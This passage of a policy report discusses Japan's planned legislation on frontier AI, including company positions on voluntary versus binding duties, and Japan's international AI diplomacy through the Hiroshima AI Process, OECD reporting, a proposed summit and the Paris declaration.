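A developer can easily check in advance whether a model will exceed a computing threshold. But one member expected models to need less computation for a given ability over time, and thought Japan should also measure what models can do. Measuring abilities would fit the law's purpose better, since a small model that can plan a cyberattack is more dangerous than a large one that cannot. However, it would require reliable tests and someone to run them, and companies would find it harder to predict whether the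 law applied to them.

Most Japanese businesses would probably notice little change. The bill would not penalise people or companies merely for using AI. The working group also doubted that a firm building another company's model into its product should automatically have the same duties as the model's provider, if the law already covered the provider.

### Voluntary or binding rules

Even the working group's outline rejects regulating AI development and use as such, and keeps the policy of promoting AI to make Japan more competitive. The disagreement is mainly about whether the most capable systems need an exception.

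Supporters of voluntary rules think broad legal duties would slow useful work and duplicate existing laws. Some members of the working group warned against using AI law for problems that privacy law or an industry's own rules could deal with. They also feared that companies unsure whether the law covered them would become too cautious.

On 11 November, Google advised the working group to avoid a rigid approach to the most advanced AI. It opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a product. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in the country, and aligned with existing reports on cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or country of origin, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

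SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, was more concerned about the burden of the rules than the principle behind them. It asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to be as effective against foreign providers as against Japanese ones, because otherwise Japanese companies would bear most of the burden.

Anthropic's Japanese branch argued for binding rules. It called voluntary efforts by AI companies "insufficient" and supported clear duties and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The duties would include reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. Anthropic also asked for one evaluation and one report that several countries would accept, and for reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty.

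The companies' positions partly follow their interests. A developer that already reports to regulators in California or Europe would pay little extra to comply with a similar Japanese rule, especially if it could submit the same report. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence that the duties would be cheap for everyone, though this does not make its argument wrong.

The government's drafters considered it "indispensable" for officials to get information quickly when AI has caused or might cause serious harm, and to be able to consider a response. They also noted that existing industry laws do not deal with companies that provide AI as a service.

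Some companies would not cooperate under Article 16, as critics of voluntary reporting would expect. This is strong evidence for making reporting compulsory, but weaker evidence for requiring safeguards, because a company can withhold information from officials and still have good safety measures, although outsiders could not easily tell. The best reason to require safeguards is that the possible harm is so large that waiting for a first serious case would be a bad way to learn that a provider had done too little.

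The 18 November outline accepted much of what the companies wanted, including protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules, less duplication of paperwork and coverage of foreign providers, though members had already raised the problem of foreign companies in October. The Cabinet Office published the written submissions of four of the six companies but withheld those of OpenAI and Sakana AI. Sakana AI's views would have been particularly useful to publish because the company's Ren Ito had sat on the expert panel above the working group.

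### Timetable and enforcement

The government planned to announce its overall proposal by the end of 2026, according to a Kyodo report cited in IT Home's *Japan Considers Penalties for Loss of Control of Frontier AI* (2026). Jiji Press reported, without giving a date, that the government wanted to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet early. Akinai reported that the Reform Council will not work out its own AI governance measures until after New Year. The bill's drafters may therefore settle the main legal questions before the council finishes those measures.

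Enforcing the law against foreign companies is likely to be harder than writing them into it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the November hearing, two of them through Japanese branches, and have good reason to stay on reasonable terms with the government. A provider with no staff or property in Japan could more easily ignore an order. Officials might then have to choose between tolerating the refusal and trying to cut off a service that people in Japan rely on.

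In October, a member of the working group raised a different problem, that of open-weight models. Someone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, and its original developer may be unknown. The outline places its duties on companies that provide AI as a service, so the government may have nobody to give orders to in that case.

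## How the headquarters takes part in AI diplomacy

Under Articles 3(5) and 17 of the AI Promotion Act, Japan is to seek a leading role in international cooperation on AI and in making international norms. Japan's main claim to such a role is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began more than two years before the headquarters was set up. The foreign ministry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications run Japan's part in the process. The headquarters sets priorities for them through the AI Basic Plan and the prime minister's instructions. Prime Minister Takaichi has also used the headquarters to push for an international AI summit in Japan.

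### The Hiroshima AI Process

At the G7 summit Kishida hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders agreed to work on international rules for generative AI. By December the G7 had a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to the internal affairs ministry's slides for an advisory group, *Report on International Trends* (2025). The voluntary code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information.

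Kishida wanted countries outside the G7 to support the same approach. In a May 2024 speech at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, he pledged to take the lead in forming global rules on the proper use of generative AI (Nordot, 2024). The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, for governments that support the process, started the same day. Most of its first members were OECD countries, according to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report for the American think tank CSIS. A Partners' Community for companies and international organisations followed in February 2025.

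Both groups have grown steadily. The figures below come from that report, Japan's statement to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (a United Nations forum), and two notices by the internal affairs ministry: *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) and *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

| | Countries and regions | Partner organisations |
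|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | not yet formed |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| Mid-2026 | about 70 | not given |

The process clearly appeals to countries well beyond the G7, including many poorer ones. But governments join by supporting its "spirit", and the group's action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary steps, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A country can be a member without changing its own rules, so the membership count is weak evidence of how members treat AI companies.

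### What companies tell the OECD

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 members settled on a questionnaire to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched it on 7 February 2025. It covers seven areas, including information security, governance, safety research and ways to show where content came from, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Each organisation describes its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. Organisations are encouraged to update their answers every year.

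The internal affairs ministry's *News & Updates* page overstates the case when it calls this a mechanism for checking compliance with the code. The OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations that take part, and it states in its disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and reviewed 25 that September. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NTT and Fujitsu. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reported that many participants were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

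This is weak evidence that the code changed anything, because the companies wrote the reports themselves and large developers have commercial reasons to test their models anyway. Finding an effect would require comparing what companies did before and after they began reporting, or comparing them with similar companies that never took part. Participants did report internal benefits from preparing their answers, according to the internal affairs ministry's *Reporting Framework* page. That is some sign of an effect, though it also comes from the companies.

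In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, intended especially for small and medium-sized firms. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models and for those that build applications or use them, and it takes account of agentic AI. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised a report. At least seven are Japanese, including SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and ABEJA.

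The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Google or Anthropic, which both took part in the first round. Either could have reported since, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. The next review will use reports the OECD received by 1 September. A wider range of participants may make reporting more normal, but reports from the few developers that build the most capable models matter far more than the total number of reports.

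### Who does the diplomatic work

When the headquarters first met, in September 2025, ministers described diplomatic work that their ministries were already doing. Murakami, then internal affairs minister, listed the Hiroshima AI Process among his ministry's existing projects, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Takeshi Iwaya, the foreign minister, said that Japan had been early to set norms for global governance and should now lead international cooperation, which he planned to pursue through summits and embassies. Ishiba then made leadership in international governance part of the plan's third pillar, on trustworthy AI.

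At the December meeting, Hayashi named the Hiroshima AI Process as one of his ministry's contributions to the first AI Basic Plan. Toshimitsu Motegi, the new foreign minister, promised to carry out the plan's diplomatic measures and to work with India, Southeast Asia and other developing regions. The Cabinet Office recorded that in November his ministry had appointed an AI policy officer at every embassy and permanent mission, partly to follow what other countries were doing.

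The two ministries also represent Japan at most of the meetings. A state minister for internal affairs read out Takaichi's *Message to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) when the group met in Tokyo in March. Takaichi had proposed international talks on principles for AI development to her G7 counterparts in 2016, when she was internal affairs minister. In June a senior foreign ministry official co-chaired the *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) in Paris. Officials from other ministries and AI companies also attended.

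G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of the most advanced AI. Akinai (2026) reported in *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* that the chair's statement included the option of a high-level specialist group.

The headquarters can change what the ministries emphasise. Jiji Press reported, for example, that its June 2026 draft of the second plan called for more cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers against misuse. But the ministries had their own networks, meetings and partner countries before the headquarters existed, and could probably continue most of this work without it.

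The Hiroshima AI Process is also the model for Japan's domestic guidelines under Article 13. Japan had led the talks that produced the process's code of conduct, so the government was partly following its own earlier work. This helps companies because they face similar expectations in Japan and abroad.

### The summit Takaichi wants to host

Governments have held large AI summits in Britain, Seoul, Paris and Delhi since 2023. Japan took part in all of them, according to the foreign ministry's *Economic Diplomacy* page, but hosted none. In December 2025 Takaichi told the headquarters to bring one to Japan as early as possible. Officials and researchers from around the world would discuss the risks of AI and other questions there, Jiji Press reported.

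At the headquarters' July 2026 meeting, the prime minister assigned Onoda to make arrangements with other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Furukawa, Onoda's successor, presumably inherited the task.

Other leaders have been supportive. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the idea in the *Japan-France Joint Statement on AI Cooperation* (2026), which also set up the dialogue between the two foreign ministries. On 28 October, Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to start a similar Japan-Germany AI High-Level Dialogue and coordinate efforts towards the summit, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

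None of these announcements gave a date or a place for the summit, and in November Takaichi was still speaking of hosting it "at an early date". The summit is the clearest case of a prime minister using the headquarters to start a new diplomatic initiative, but nearly a year later Japan was still gathering support for it.

### Cyberattacks, loss of control and the Paris declaration

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Takaichi described AI as an engine of global growth whose risks needed proper attention, according to the foreign ministry's account of the *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Speaking online to a French-hosted meeting on 9 November, she said that the most advanced AI was creating new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control. She considered international cooperation essential because the effects cross borders,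 Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

Murakami had already mentioned loss of control at the headquarters' first meeting, as a problem that others had raised. It is now also one of the reasons for revising the Act.

Governments and companies signed a declaration at the November meeting, but it is unclear when Japan joined them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Sakana AI among the companies but does not include Japan among its six governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, including Japan, but not Sakana AI.

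A day later, Michael Ziegler (2026) still reported on the German-language site Sumikai that Takaichi had not signed. The declaration remained open to new supporters, so Japan probably joined after the first list came out. The Dutch list is the better evidence because it is official and later than the Canadian one.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models they control. The declaration also covers reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it "lacks teeth", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

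The criticism applies particularly to Japan, where national safety standards are still voluntary, so a promise to obey them means little. The planned bill would give the promise some legal force, at least for the providers it covers.

The declaration also gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which should help make different countries' test methods and results comparable. AISI has belonged to the network since 2024, when the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Membership could be especially valuable to a country that relies heavily on foreign models. If AISI can trust another institute's tests, it can spend its time on what others are likely to miss, such as how a model behaves in Japanese, though it would still need access to the models.

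### Whether Japan leads on norms

Japanese ministers and officials often say that Japan leads the international debate, and they usually cite the Hiroshima AI Process as the first set of international norms for advanced AI. The claim is fair for 2023, when Japan held the G7 presidency, started the talks and had an agreed code by the end of the year. The Paris signatories still named the process first among the earlier efforts they were building on.

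Since then, other governments and organisations have done much of the work on the code. The G7 designed the reporting system under Italy's presidency, the OECD runs it, and the second version launched in Paris. Japan has mainly contributed by recruiting supporters rather than writing rules. That support matters because the code depends on goodwill.

Japan has moved towards binding AI rules later than others. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy alongside Canada, after eleven other signatories. The European Union and California also set legal duties for developers of advanced models before Japan had drafted its own.

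The bill now in preparation need not conflict with the Hiroshima AI Process. If reports under the process counted towards the new legal duty, as Anthropic has asked, companies would not have to describe the same safeguards twice. But the OECD does not treat its questionnaire as equivalent to other frameworks, so Japan would have to decide which answers satisfied the duty. A yearly public report could cover a company's routine safety measures, but officials would still need a prompt report after serious harm, and that report may include details too sensitive to publish.

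A binding law can work alongside a voluntary code if the law covers only the most capable systems and the code covers everyone else, although passing one might look awkward after the government has spent years asking other countries to support the code. Other members of the Friends Group could also learn from Japan's difficulties with voluntary inquiries under Article 16.
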